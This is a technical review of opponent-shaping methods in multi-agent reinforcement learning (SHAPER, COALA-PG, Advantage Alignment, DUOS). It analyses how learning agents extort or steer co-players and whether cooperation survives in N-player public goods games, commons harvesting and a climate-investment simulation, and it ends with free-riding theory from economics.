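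Snowdrift gave the opposite result, with welfare rising as shapers replaced naive learners. Only one player has to shovel, and a shaper that refuses leaves the job to someone else. When several naive learners remain, each can wait for another to shovel, and sometimes nobody does. When only one remains and all the shapers refuse, it learns to shovel every time. Souly and colleagues describe the additional shapers as helping to coordinate which naive learner is exploited. Total welfare rises because the road is always cleared, but one player does all the shoveling. Welfare averages alone would make this look like more cooperation.

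In the commons and the stag hunt, adding shapers did not raise welfare. However, two shapers coordinated in the three-player games, with one cooperating and the other defecting. The naive learner also cooperated, which met the minimum of two cooperators. In the commons, this gives the cooperating shaper and the naive learner 2 points each and the defecting shaper 5, the highest possible total. Both cooperators would lose by stopping, so this is stable even if each shaper maximizes only its own reward.

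With more players or more shapers, the shapers failed to coordinate. Yet a fairly simple and profitable strategy was available in the four- and five-player commons. If two shapers always contributed, they would need only one naive learner to join them. That learner would gain 2 points by joining, and the shapers would each get 2 instead of nothing.

The search may have difficulty finding shapers that contribute often enough to get the naive learners contributing again. The published settings start the shapers with all their parameters at zero, which makes them choose almost at random. Once the naive learners have stopped contributing, one of them has a reason to start again only if both shapers contribute together more than 60% of the time. If the shapers choose independently, each must contribute more than 77% of the time. In the five-player stag hunt, each must hunt more than 91% of the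 time. Below those rates, each extra contribution loses a shaper 3 points without giving the naive learners a reason to contribute. Evolution strategies move the parameters in small steps towards higher rewards, so they would tend to lead the shapers away from contributing.

This makes it difficult to say whether shaping itself or the way the shapers were trained caused the failure. Adding shapers also gives the search more parameters to adjust, but the paper lists only one population size, 100. With a larger population or a better starting policy, the search might have found the cooperative arrangement. Souly and colleagues treat the result as evidence of a limitation of the approach, which may be right, but their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

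Training the shapers together should make coordination easier, because each shaper always has the same partners and the search can reward a group for dividing up the roles. The failures in the larger games are therefore a bad sign for independent shapers, which would have to coordinate with partners they had not trained with. The three-player successes are less informative about independent shapers. If two shapers from different groups had both learned to defect and rely on their partner to contribute, they would get nothing when they met. Souly and colleagues did not mix shapers from different groups, so their results don't show whether these divisions of labour would survive.

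### Work since 2023

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the study or a test of SHAPER in groups of more than five. The closest later work on the same kind of shaper, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, returned to pairs. In a repeated stag hunt, two naive language-model agents averaged 1.30 points per round, and both settled on hare in 90% of runs. When a shaper replaced one of them, both agents hunted stag in every run and averaged about 3.96 points per round.

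That result shows this kind of shaper can solve a coordination problem with one partner. It doesn't contradict the failures in larger groups, because in the two-player game the shaper needs to persuade only one learner, and neither player gains by switching once both hunt stag. In Souly and colleagues' version, a shaper may have to persuade two learners at once, and every player beyond the minimum is better off staying out.

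*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* is the only extension to noticeably larger groups, and it changes both the method and the game. It applies Advantage Alignment to a climate-investment simulation with up to ten agents and reports good outcomes. But all the companies share one set of parameters and all the investors share another, so the paper doesn't test whether separately trained shapers can coordinate.

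Researchers already have software for a larger test. *Pax*, a public code base cited by Souly and colleagues, comes from UCL DARK, a research group at University College London. It includes matrix games for any number of players and an N-player version of STORM, a family of grid-world games. Souly and colleagues suggested STORM as a next step because its agents see only part of their surroundings and need many moves to cooperate or defect. The matrix games would be the better place to start, since researchers could enlarge the group while keeping the payoff per contribution and the required share of cooperators the same.

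## Does the route by which two shapers reach cooperation work in a group?

When two shapers meet, each tries to steer the other for its own benefit, so it isn't obvious why they should end up cooperating. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. The best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, but when two extortioners play each other, each has a reason to cooperate more. In a population that contains both naive learners and shapers, the shapers face both kinds of opponent, so they learn to extort and then to cooperate with one another.

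The explanation and its tests cover two players. In a larger group, the first step weakens, the second can still work if enough players extort, and the third depends heavily on the group's composition.

### How mutual extortion becomes cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues use, cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 2, the same payoff changes as in the three-player public goods game from earlier. If an extortioner gains three times as much as its co-player, the most responsive version of its strategy raises its chance of cooperating next time by 5/7 whenever the co-player cooperates. The co-player gives up 1 point and gets back 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43. Tit-for-tat would return 2. A greedier extortioner returns less, but always more than 1, because otherwise its co-player would have no reason to cooperate.

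If the co-player is also an extortioner, both have the same reason to cooperate, and each becomes more cooperative in response to the other.

Meulemans and colleagues first tested this route with exact gradients and policies that remember only the last round. A shaper that began by always defecting learned to extort naive learners, and two shapers trained this way then learned to cooperate with each other. In another test over 32 runs, shapers that trained against both naive learners and other shapers learned to cooperate. Shapers that trained only against other shapers could not escape mutual defection, because they never saw a co-player learn from their behaviour.

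In the mixed population, always defecting is no longer an equilibrium. A shaper that always defects can do better by sometimes cooperating after a round in which only its co-player cooperated, since this teaches naive learners that cooperation is rewarded. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, because other policies shape naive learners faster. Shapers that started from tit-for-tat moved away from it but still cooperated fully with one another.

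The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperate. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its co-player's current policy. If the agent simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real co-player, which is itself a shaper, so both pressures are present. After 20 steps, the simulated learner differs too much from the co-player, so only the pressure to extort remains, and two such agents do badly against each other.

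Meulemans and colleagues then trained recurrent neural networks with a new method, COALA-PG. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of games played in parallel, so one move has a small effect on the update, but the update affects every later game. COALA-PG therefore credits each move with the later returns from the whole batch. Each shaper met a naive learner in 75% of its matches and another shaper in the rest, without being told which. The shapers extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. The same networks defected when trained with M-FOS's update rule or without naive learners.

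The results were similar in CleanUp-lite, a small grid world in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Players can "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for five steps. COALA-PG shapers got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. When the shapers played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than agents trained with other methods.

The populations described as groups in the paper are pools of possible opponents, and every match had two players. The prisoner's dilemma pool held four shapers and ten naive learners, and the CleanUp-lite pool held three of each.

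### Agents that learn within a game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that the route doesn't require separate naive learners. They trained sequence models, which base each move on the whole history of the game, on a prisoner's dilemma lasting 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent. In the other half, its opponent followed a fixed strategy defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

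The agents didn't know which kind of opponent they faced, so they learned to work out its strategy during the game and adapt. This adaptation is a fast form of learning, and it makes them open to extortion, just as naive learners are. Over many games, they also learn to extort others that adapt in this way. Weis and colleagues trained agents with a standard method called A2C and with a new one based on predicting how the game will continue, and both led to cooperation.

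Two changes to the training made the agents defect instead. In one, Weis and colleagues gave each agent the exact strategy of a fixed opponent, or a signal that it was facing another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies from training. Either way, the agents no longer needed to adapt during a game, so there was no adaptation for their opponents to shape.

Weis and colleagues also tested the steps separately. They trained an agent against fixed strategies only, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. With A2C, it earned about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation. Two extortioners trained against each other moved towards cooperation, but some A2C pairs later fell back into defection. The second step can therefore be unstable even with two players.

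### Extorting several learners at once

Neither paper tests a larger group, so the calculations below are analysis, not reported results. Suppose cooperating still takes 1 point from a player and now gives 2 to each co-player. An extortioner's chance of cooperating rises linearly with the share of its co-players who cooperated last time, from 0 if none did to 5/7 if all did. The other players don't react to earlier moves. The table shows how much a player gets back, without discounting, for cooperating once, including the effect of the extortioners' later reactions to one another. A player gains by cooperating if the return is above 1.

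| Players (N) | One co-player extorts | All co-players extort | All but one extort | Extortioners needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 2.22 | 0.71 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 2.73 | 1.25 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 3.08 | 1.67 | 3 of 4 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 5 of 9 |

With this rule, a lone player can't extort two or more learners in the strict sense, because their best reply is to defect. Like the lone shaper playing proportional tit-for-tat, it can still gain by delaying their defection. If the learners start out cooperating some of the time and learn in small steps, then in a group of three the extortioner earns about 2.9 times as much over the whole decline in cooperation as it would by always defecting. The ratio is about 1.4 in a group of five and 1.1 in a group of ten. A player that always defects therefore still has an incentive to change,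 but the incentive gets weaker as the group grows.

This limit applies to a fixed rule. SHAPER can change its behaviour as the learners adapt, and it did exploit them in Souly and colleagues' three-player games.

### Pressure from several extortioners

The second step looks more promising, because pressure from several extortioners adds up. If everyone in a group of ten extorts, a player gets back 3.91 for cooperating, compared with 1.43 in a pair. But cooperation becomes worthwhile in a group of ten only once five of a player's nine co-players are extortioners, and the first step gives each of them only a weak incentive to become one.

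In groups of four or more, second-order free-riding is also possible. One extortioner can stop reacting to the other players and cooperate all the time. The others still reward cooperation, so cooperating remains in every player's interest. But if too many players stop reacting, defection becomes more profitable again.

### One move for everyone

The third step, which relies on a mixed population, is where pairs and groups differ most. In the experiments with pairs, a shaper could extort a naive learner in one match and cooperate with another shaper in the next. In a public goods game, it may face both kinds of co-player at once, and it can't withhold cooperation from the naive learners without also withholding it from the other shapers.

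The right mixture may also depend on group size. If a quarter of the population are extortioners and groups form at random, a player faces enough of them to make cooperation worthwhile in 25% of pairs, but in only 6% of groups of three and 5% of groups of ten. If half are extortioners, the figures are 50%, 25% and 50%. A population that produces cooperation in pairs might therefore fail to do so in larger groups because it contains too few extortioners.

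### Working out who is responding

In a two-player game, an agent knows that every move it sees comes from the same co-player. In a group, it may see only how many players cooperated. If that number rises from three to four after the agent cooperates, another player may have responded to the agent, responded to someone else, or chosen at random.

Seeing every individual move would help, but the agent would still have much more to infer than in a pair. A fixed strategy of the kind Weis and colleagues used has five probabilities in a pair. With ten players, a strategy that responds separately to each combination of last-round moves has 1,025, so the agent would have to infer 9,225 probabilities for its nine co-players from the 900 moves it sees in 100 rounds. If each co-player responded only to its own last move and the number of others who cooperated, the agent would have 189 probabilities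 to infer, with about five observations for each, compared with 20 in a pair.

This makes the result about revealing opponents' identities harder to extend to groups. Hiding what kind of opponent an agent faces forces it to adapt in a pair, but in a group the agent may also need to know who made each move. Without that, it may be unable to adapt well enough for anyone to extort it. Labelling each player's moves without revealing whether that player is a learner would separate the two kinds of information.

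### The closest group experiment

The nearest evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that total welfare in the N-player prisoner's dilemma fell when shapers became the majority. Those groups still included naive learners, whom the shapers could profit by exploiting, so the fall doesn't show whether shapers would bring one another to cooperate in a group without naive learners.

The training was different too. Meulemans and colleagues' shapers met naive learners in some matches and shapers in others, so they experienced each pressure separately. Souly and colleagues trained whole groups together and selected the most successful groups. Their finding that a minority of shapers did best doesn't confirm the account either. A mixture helped in both studies, but Souly and colleagues' benefit came from naive learners who cooperated while being exploited, whereas Meulemans and colleagues'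 came from shapers who learned to cooperate with each other. A direct test would train shapers in groups drawn from a mixed population, then check whether they cooperate in groups made up only of shapers.

### Later work on pairs

Newer studies extend shaping to language models and to learned update rules, but their main experiments still have two players. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests only the first step, in which a shaper plays a naive learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, its language-model shaper earned 3.96 points a round and the naive learner 0.10, whereas two naive learners earned 1 each. This is harsher than extortion, since the naive learner would have done better by always defecting. In Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, the shaper earned 2.98 and the naive learner 1.01.

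Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models with Advantage Alignment. Standard reinforcement learning made every model they tested greedy. With Advantage Alignment, most of the eight runs produced agents that cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation, but two still ended in greedy play. New learners came to cooperate when trained against frozen copies of the trained agents, but a learner trained in the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, learned to exploit it.

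Varied opponents also helped in a game about dividing items, where agents that sometimes played older versions of themselves averaged 111 points, compared with 83 for those that played only the current version. Without the shaping term, the agents became greedy even when they played older versions. Weis and colleagues needed no shaping term, perhaps because many of their random strategies rewarded an agent for adapting, which old copies of a greedy agent would rarely do. Piche and colleagues list their focus on two-player games as a limitation.

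*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method for training the shaper's learning rule. The rule is a network that uses an agent's own experience to update its policy after each match. It trained with copies of itself 40% of the time, naive learners another 40%, and players that almost always cooperated or defected the remaining 20%. In the prisoner's dilemma, it eventually got naive learners to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. Two copies cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds.

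This looks like the route Meulemans and colleagues describe, but the cooperation between copies has a simpler explanation. During training, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both copies' returns, which rewards cooperation directly. A version trained only against copies of itself, with no naive learners, also reached full cooperation.

Their tournament provides better evidence that shapers need to train against more than naive learners. SHAPER and M-FOS had trained only against naive learners, and got the lowest scores in Chicken when each played a copy of itself. Both had learned to drive straight at an opponent that would give way, so the copies mostly crashed into each other.

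## Does Advantage Alignment keep cooperation going with more players?

Two studies have applied Advantage Alignment to groups of seven or more agents, and both report good outcomes. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rule and tested it on seven agents that share a stock of apples. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applied it to companies and investors facing climate risk. However, most of the agents in each study were copies of one or two networks, so the results are weaker evidence about separate learners than the group sizes suggest.

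### From advantages to a shaping rule

An advantage measures how much better an action did than expected. Let $Q^i(s,a)$ be the total reward player $i$ can expect once the players have taken the joint action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V^i(s)$ the total it expects before anyone acts. Player $i$'s advantage is the difference:

$$A^i(s,a)=Q^i(s,a)-V^i(s)$$

In practice a second network, the critic, estimates these values. Standard policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. It ignores how the action affected other agents.

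Advantage Alignment adds the assumption that the co-player, player 2, chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$. Player 2 is then more likely to choose actions with higher expected return, so player 1 can encourage one of those actions by raising player 2's expected return from it.

Suppose player 2 does something at step $k$ that helps player 1, so that $A^1_k$ is positive. Player 1 can't change the immediate reward player 2 got for this, but its own policy affects the rewards that follow. It should therefore favour later actions that have a positive advantage for player 2. If player 2's action was harmful, player 1 should favour later actions that hurt player 2. Each earlier step $k$ thus contributes $A^1_kA^2_t$ to the weight on player 1's action at step $t$. Adding up these products, with a discount factor $\gamma$, gives a modified advantage for player 1:

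$$A^{1*}_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

Player 1 then learns as usual, with $A^{1*}$ in place of $A^1$. The factor in brackets, player 1's past advantages, determines how it treats player 2. If that factor is positive, actions that help player 2 become more likely. If it is negative, the shaping term points away from the update that would increase player 2's return, as Piche and colleagues explain.

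The derivation is approximate because it drops the denominator that makes the co-player's probabilities sum to one. Duque and colleagues also changed the formula in their implementation because it worked better to weight every earlier step equally and divide by the time elapsed. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat.

The rule avoids second derivatives, so it takes much less compute than LOLA. But it needs the co-player's advantages, so the agent must know the co-player's rewards and train a critic on them. In the negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made both players' valuations public because otherwise the method would have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

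Advantage Alignment's shaping term is provably zero at a Nash equilibrium, where no action that a player uses does better or worse than expected. The method therefore doesn't disturb a stable cooperative outcome. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the term doesn't push a group that always defects towards cooperation. The players must explore or start from favourable policies before the term can help them cooperate.

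### One step with three players

For a larger group, the appendix to the paper replaces the co-player's advantage with the sum of all the co-players' advantages:

$$A^{i*}_t=A^i_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\right)\sum_{j\neq i}A^j_t$$

Take the three-player public goods game from earlier, in which a player who contributes loses 1 point and gives each co-player 2. Suppose everyone currently contributes half the time, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Each player then expects 4.5 points a round, and its advantage is its payoff minus 4.5. Let $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

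In the first round, players 1 and 2 contribute and player 3 does not. The payoffs are 4, 4 and 7, so the advantages are −0.5, −0.5 and 2.5. In the second round, the factor for player 1's past is therefore 0.9 × (−0.5), or −0.45. If everyone makes the same choice again, the co-players' advantages add up to 2, and player 1's modified advantage is

$$-0.5+0.9\times(-0.45)\times 2=-1.31$$

If player 1 keeps its units instead, the payoffs are 5, 2 and 5. The co-players' advantages add up to −2, and the same calculation gives +1.31. For a naive learner, keeping is better by 1 point. Advantage Alignment increases this gap to 2.62, so player 1 learns to stop contributing after a round in which player 2 contributed.

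The next table shows, for every possible first round, how much player 1's modified advantage in the second round changes if player 1 contributes instead of keeping. For a naive learner, every entry would be −1.

| Player 1's choice in the first round | Neither co-player contributed | One did | Both did |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contribute | −9.1 | −2.6 | 3.9 |
| Keep | −5.9 | 0.6 | 7.1 |

Player 1 reciprocates, since the entries rise with the number of co-players who contributed, but it doesn't matter which ones did. The factor for the past measures player 1's own fortune, and the rule applies that one factor to the whole group. Even if player 1 had a move that affected only one co-player, the rule would give it no more reason to help player 2, who contributed, than player 3, who did not. The entries are lower in the first row because player 1's own contribution counts as part of its bad fortune.

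The rule's assumptions allow it to treat opponents differently. In the three-player derivation, the weight on player 2's advantage should be the average effect of player 2's own action on player 1. In the example, this effect is +1 for player 2 and −1 for player 3, so player 1 would want to reward player 2 and punish player 3. The published formula replaces both averages with player 1's total advantage in that round, which is easy to measure from a single run of play but combines the effects of everyone's actions. The substitution matters less with two players, because player 1's own action is then the only other one affecting the total.

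The shaping term also gets stronger as the group grows. With the same payoffs, contributing raises the sum of the co-players' advantages by 4 in a group of three and by 12 in a group of seven, so the same $\beta$ puts three times as much weight on the group's welfare in the larger group. This doesn't overcome the dilution of player 1's influence, since player 1 still makes one contribution decision for everyone.

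### Seven agents and six apple bushes

Duque and colleagues tested the N-player rule on Commons Harvest Open, a game from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent environments. Seven agents move around a map with six apple bushes and get 1 point for each apple they eat. Eaten apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and don't grow back if none remain. Everyone does better if the agents leave some apples on each bush, but an agent that holds back may lose those apples to another agent. Each agent sees an image of only its immediate surroundings and can "zap" other agents.

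During training, five agents used the current version of the network and two used earlier versions. Only the first five supplied data for the updates. The test then placed five copies of the finished agent with two exploiters. The score is the average return of the five copies, on a scale meant to run from 0 for an agent that moves at random to 1 for a trained exploiter. (The exploiter itself averages 0.83 in the published results, so the scale is best used for comparisons.)

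| Training method | First scenario | Second scenario | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO, own reward | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PPO, summed rewards | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a standard policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The other baselines averaged between 0.52 and 0.94.

The agents trained on summed rewards did worst, probably at least partly because they had no defence against the exploiters. In the two-player negotiation game, Duque and colleagues found that such agents did well with each other but kept cooperating with an ordinary PPO agent that exploited them. Training agents to maximise the group's total reward gives them little incentive to learn retaliation.

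The lead over the other methods is large, but it comes from comparing the best agents. Duque and colleagues followed the rules of the Melting Pot contest by training ten agents with different random seeds, selecting the best and evaluating it 100 times. The 100 evaluations are a good measure of that agent's performance, but not of how often training produces such an agent.

What the agents learned depended heavily on $\beta$:

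- At $\beta=0.5$, most runs produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as they could.
- At $\beta=1$, agents guarded a bush. They ate from it with moderate restraint and zapped any agent that approached. This policy got the best test score.
- At $\beta=2$, most runs produced agents that moved around the bushes on fixed paths and ate only some of the apples on each. This gave the highest return for the group as a whole, but greedy agents could exploit it, and it did badly in the test.

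The best score thus came from agents that divided up the commons and defended their shares. Zapping targets a specific intruder, and the agent doesn't need the formula to identify the offender, because it is the one standing next to the bush. The agent that drives off an intruder also keeps the apples, so it has a selfish reason to guard them and much less temptation to leave the work to others.

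This makes Commons Harvest a favourable case for a rule that doesn't distinguish between co-players. The greedy result at $\beta=0.5$ suggests that the shaping term helped produce restraint, since self-interest was present at every value of $\beta$. But the test score doesn't measure global welfare. It leaves out the exploiters' apples, and the policy that was best for the group did not score highest.

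### Companies and investors

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* used a simulation called InvestESG, which covers 100 years and by default has five companies and three investors. Each year, companies decide what share of their capital to spend on mitigating climate change, and investors decide which companies to fund. The probability of a harmful event of type $e$ (extreme heat, heavy rain or drought) in year $t$ is

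$$P^e_t=\frac{\mu_e t}{1+\lambda_e U_t}+P^e_0$$

$\mu_e$ sets how fast the risk grows, $U_t$ is the total the companies have spent on mitigation, and $\lambda_e$ is how effective that spending is. A company pays the full cost of its own mitigation, but the lower risk benefits every company.

The paper proves that a simplified version is a social dilemma for some values of $\lambda_e$, meaning that mitigation benefits the group but not the individual company doing it. If mitigation is less effective than this, it isn't worthwhile even for the group. If it is more effective, a company gains by mitigating alone. The proof assumes that investors never move their money, that each funds a single company and that no company has mitigated before.

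With its original settings, the simulation was barely a dilemma. Giving investors an overwhelming preference for green companies made almost no difference to total wealth or mitigation. The researchers therefore multiplied $\lambda_e$ by a factor $\alpha$. They tried 1, 50, 70 and 100, and chose $\alpha=70$ because agents with different incentives behaved clearly differently at that value. Their main experiments used the full simulation without the simplifying assumptions.

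At that setting, Advantage Alignment agents with no green incentives finished with more total wealth than every group of PPO agents, including those with strong green incentives. They reached the same final climate risk while spending the least on mitigation. They invested mainly when risk was rising, whereas PPO agents invested erratically throughout.

In a social dilemma, selfish companies should spend too little on mitigation, but the paper describes the PPO agents without green incentives as spending too much. Advantage Alignment's higher wealth therefore seems to come at least partly from better timing, not only from overcoming free-riding.

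A second experiment varied the number of players while keeping the initial capital the same. It compared Advantage Alignment with PPO agents that each maximised the sum of everyone's rewards. With more than two companies and two investors, the summed-reward agents no longer found the policies that maximise total wealth, whether they used individual critics or a central one. Advantage Alignment kept finding about the same solution "up to 10 agents". In the caption, 2 means two companies and two investors, so "10 agents" probably means ten of each, or 20 in total.

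The smallest groups in this experiment may not face a dilemma. In the simplified model, a company's private gain from mitigation is proportional to its share of total capital. A single company therefore has no conflict between private and collective gain, while each of $M$ equal companies will act alone only if mitigation is $M$ times as effective. In a separate run with one company and one investor, mitigation rose sharply at an $\alpha$ of about 30. If that run had the same total capital, the threshold for acting alone would be about 60 with two companies and 90 with three, so at $\alpha=70$ free-riding would be a problem only with three or more companies.

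The paper suggests that summed-reward training fails because it is harder for each agent to identify which changes in the total it caused. That is plausible and consistent with noise generally growing with group size. But Advantage Alignment also sums the other players' advantages, so its shaping term has a similar problem, and its success in larger groups needs a further explanation.

### What shared parameters can explain

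One possible explanation is that the Advantage Alignment agents shared networks. The PPO agents had separate networks because sharing made PPO worse. The PPO agents also made four passes over each batch of data instead of one. The paper compares the best version of each method, which is reasonable for choosing a method but doesn't isolate the effect of the shaping term.

When ten companies share one company network, each update uses the experience of all ten, which helps to offset the extra noise. A separate network learns only from its own company's decisions.

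Sharing a network also prevents free-riding between copies. A company with its own network might learn to save money by no longer rewarding the others for mitigating, while the others carried on as before. When all companies share a network, any such change applies to all of them, so none can benefit from relying on the others. The same is true of the five current copies in Commons Harvest training. Copies can still act differently because they are in different places or have different amounts of capital, but they can't adopt different strategies for the same situation.

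Copies in similar positions also make similar choices, which could explain why Advantage Alignment spread capital almost evenly across companies in InvestESG and why the companies shared the cost of mitigation. The separate PPO networks concentrated wealth in fewer companies.

Sharing a network doesn't produce cooperation alone. A naive learner credits each action only with the reward of the copy that took it. In the linear public goods game, every copy's update therefore favors keeping its units, and the shared network learns to defect. Sharing probably helps protect reciprocity once the shaping term has introduced it.

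The group experiments also don't test shaping directly. In the Commons Harvest test, all seven policies were fixed, so there was no learning to influence. The test shows that the trained agents cope well with exploiters, but not that they can change what another agent learns. Piche and colleagues came closer to testing this by training new learners against frozen agents, but only in pairs.

### The lagging critic

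The InvestESG paper proposes another explanation, which has little to do with responding to co-players. Let $b^i$ be the average value of player $i$'s past factor during training. The modified advantage then splits into two parts:

$$A^{i*}_t=\left(A^i_t+\beta\gamma b^i\sum_{j\neq i}A^j_t\right)+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k-b^i\right)\sum_{j\neq i}A^j_t$$

The first part gives the other players' advantages a constant weight, whatever they did. If $\beta\gamma b^i=1$, it is the same as training on summed rewards. The second part is the reciprocal one, and its sign depends on whether the player has recently done better or worse than usual.

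With a perfect critic, $b^i$ would be zero. But critics learn from experience, so while returns are rising they predict the lower returns of an earlier policy. Actions then look better than expected on average, $b^i$ is positive, and agents favour actions that help the others. The effect fades as the critic's predictions catch up. According to the paper, this bias keeps agents away from defection at the start of training, when they might otherwise get stuck there.

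The argument depends on returns rising. In the three-player public goods game, the payoffs of naive learners that start by contributing half the time fall from 4.5 to 3 as they all learn to defect. A lagging critic would then overestimate returns, making $b^i$ negative, and the same term would favour actions that hurt the others. In Commons Harvest and InvestESG, returns probably rise at first because agents have so much to learn about eating apples or investing. In a simple matrix game, the bias could favour actions that help or hurt the others, depending on whether the shaping term or the incentive to defect takes effect first.

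The bias may also have been weaker in Commons Harvest, where Duque and colleagues normalised the advantages. If they subtracted the mean before summing the past advantages, this would have removed most of $b^i$. A temporary version of summed-reward training also can't fully explain why Advantage Alignment succeeded in groups where summed-reward training failed. The two methods would still have to differ in some other way, such as parameter sharing or the reciprocal part of the rule.

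Errors in estimated values have helped cooperation before without any shaping. Duque and colleagues cite earlier work in which Q-learning agents that began with overly optimistic values and trained in self-play learned to play Pavlov in the prisoner's dilemma. Pavlov repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, and two players using it can sustain cooperation. Those agents' error was in the opposite direction, but the example shows why cooperation in self-play is weak evidence of shaping.

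### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test the critic's role by training two altered versions of the rule. The first would subtract a running estimate of $b^i$ from the past factor, which removes the constant bias but keeps the reciprocity. The second would use only that estimate, so that agents give others' advantages the same weight regardless of past behavior. If the second version cooperates as well as the original, the agents don't need reciprocity to learn cooperation. If only the first does, the bias is unimportant.

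Each version of Advantage Alignment should be trained once with shared parameters and once with a separate network for every agent. If the agents still cooperated with separate networks, that would be much stronger evidence for the method, since any one of them could have learned to free-ride. The PPO baselines, including the one trained on summed rewards, should be trained both ways too. The N-player prisoner's dilemma, with its fixed payoff steps, would be a better setting than InvestESG.

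A test of shaping itself needs some players to be naive learners with their own networks. Their cooperation might rise because of shaping or because of some other feature of the training. A useful control would have them play against recordings of the Advantage Alignment agents' moves from other games, so that the recorded players cooperate just as often but can't react. If the naive learners cooperate more with the live agents than with the recordings, those agents' reactions must be influencing what they learn.

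## Can learners free-ride on the shaping done by others?

A learner can free-ride on shaping whenever the benefits reach players who didn't help to produce them. In a public goods game they nearly always do, because each contribution benefits everyone. Economists and sociologists have studied the same problem among people for decades, usually with punishment instead of shaping. They predict that self-interested players will punish too little, although people in experiments often punish more than the theory predicts.

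### What shaping costs, and who gains

A shaper has to give up some reward. In the repeated game with $m=0.6$ and a discount factor of 0.9, a shaper that fully reciprocates while its co-players contribute half the time loses about 0.18 points a round compared with never contributing. Retaliation can also lower its reward. If the shaper in the three-player game stops contributing to punish a free-rider, and the other contributor then stops too, the shaper's payoff falls from 4 to 3.

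Shaping can also slow the agent's own learning. A gradient-based shaper follows the sum of its naive gradient and a shaping term, so it improves more slowly at the task when these point in different directions. Shaping also requires extra computation. M-FOS avoids the higher-order derivatives that Lu and colleagues list as a drawback of earlier methods, but it has to play through its co-players' whole course of learning many times. Finally, others can exploit a shaper that cooperates in order to teach them until they learn, or indefinitely if they never do.

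The benefits of shaping are spread much more widely. If the shaper gets player 2 to contribute in the three-player game, the shaper and player 3 each gain 2 points, though player 3 did nothing to bring this about. With ten players and the same payoff changes per contribution, one new contribution gives the others 18 points in total, and the shaper gets only 2 of them. Player 2 loses 1 point by contributing, so it gains only if others respond. Once everybody contributes, everybody is better off, including players who did no shaping.

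### Paying for incentives is also a contribution

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to a shared benefit unless they also have a "selective" incentive, which rewards individuals who contribute or punishes those who don't. But somebody has to supply that incentive, and Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, pointed out that supplying it provides another public good that people can free-ride on.

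Let $G(k)$ be what a player gains when $k$ others cooperate. Let $p_k$ be the probability that $k$ of them cooperate without the incentive, and $p'_k$ the probability with it. If using the incentive costs $U$, a self-interested player uses it only when

$$\sum_k (p'_k-p_k)\,G(k) > U$$

A shaper considers how far it can change its co-players' behaviour and what that change is worth to it. It doesn't count the gains to everyone else, so shaping that would be worthwhile for the group may not happen.

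Oliver's condition is separate from the condition for contributing, so a player may have good reason to pay others to contribute even when contributing itself would be a loss. At $m=0.6$, for example, a player profits from paying others directly for their contributions but loses by contributing.

Rewards and punishments also differ in how their costs change as more players cooperate. In a group of ten where an incentive costs 0.5 per recipient, rewarding cooperators costs 0.5 when one player cooperates and 4.5 when nine do. Punishing defectors costs 4.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Reciprocating with contributions is a form of reward, so a shaper that does this bears a higher cost as it succeeds, and it has the most to gain from stopping once its co-players have learned to cooperate.

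*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) explains how punishment could evolve in larger groups. Punishers give up little when defectors are rare, whereas cooperators give up something every time they cooperate. But Oliver describes a weakness. When cooperation is high, enforcers relax to save resources, defection then spreads, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again.

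Learners still have some incentive to free-ride when shaping lowers their own payoff only slightly. Henrich and Boyd summarise a 1992 result from Boyd and Richerson that punishers can spread at first if they gain more from punishing than they lose, but cannot exceed a modest share of the population. Cooperators who don't punish can exploit them by benefiting from the resulting cooperation without enforcing it. For shaping, this suggests a few shapers and many beneficiaries, rather than no shapers at all.

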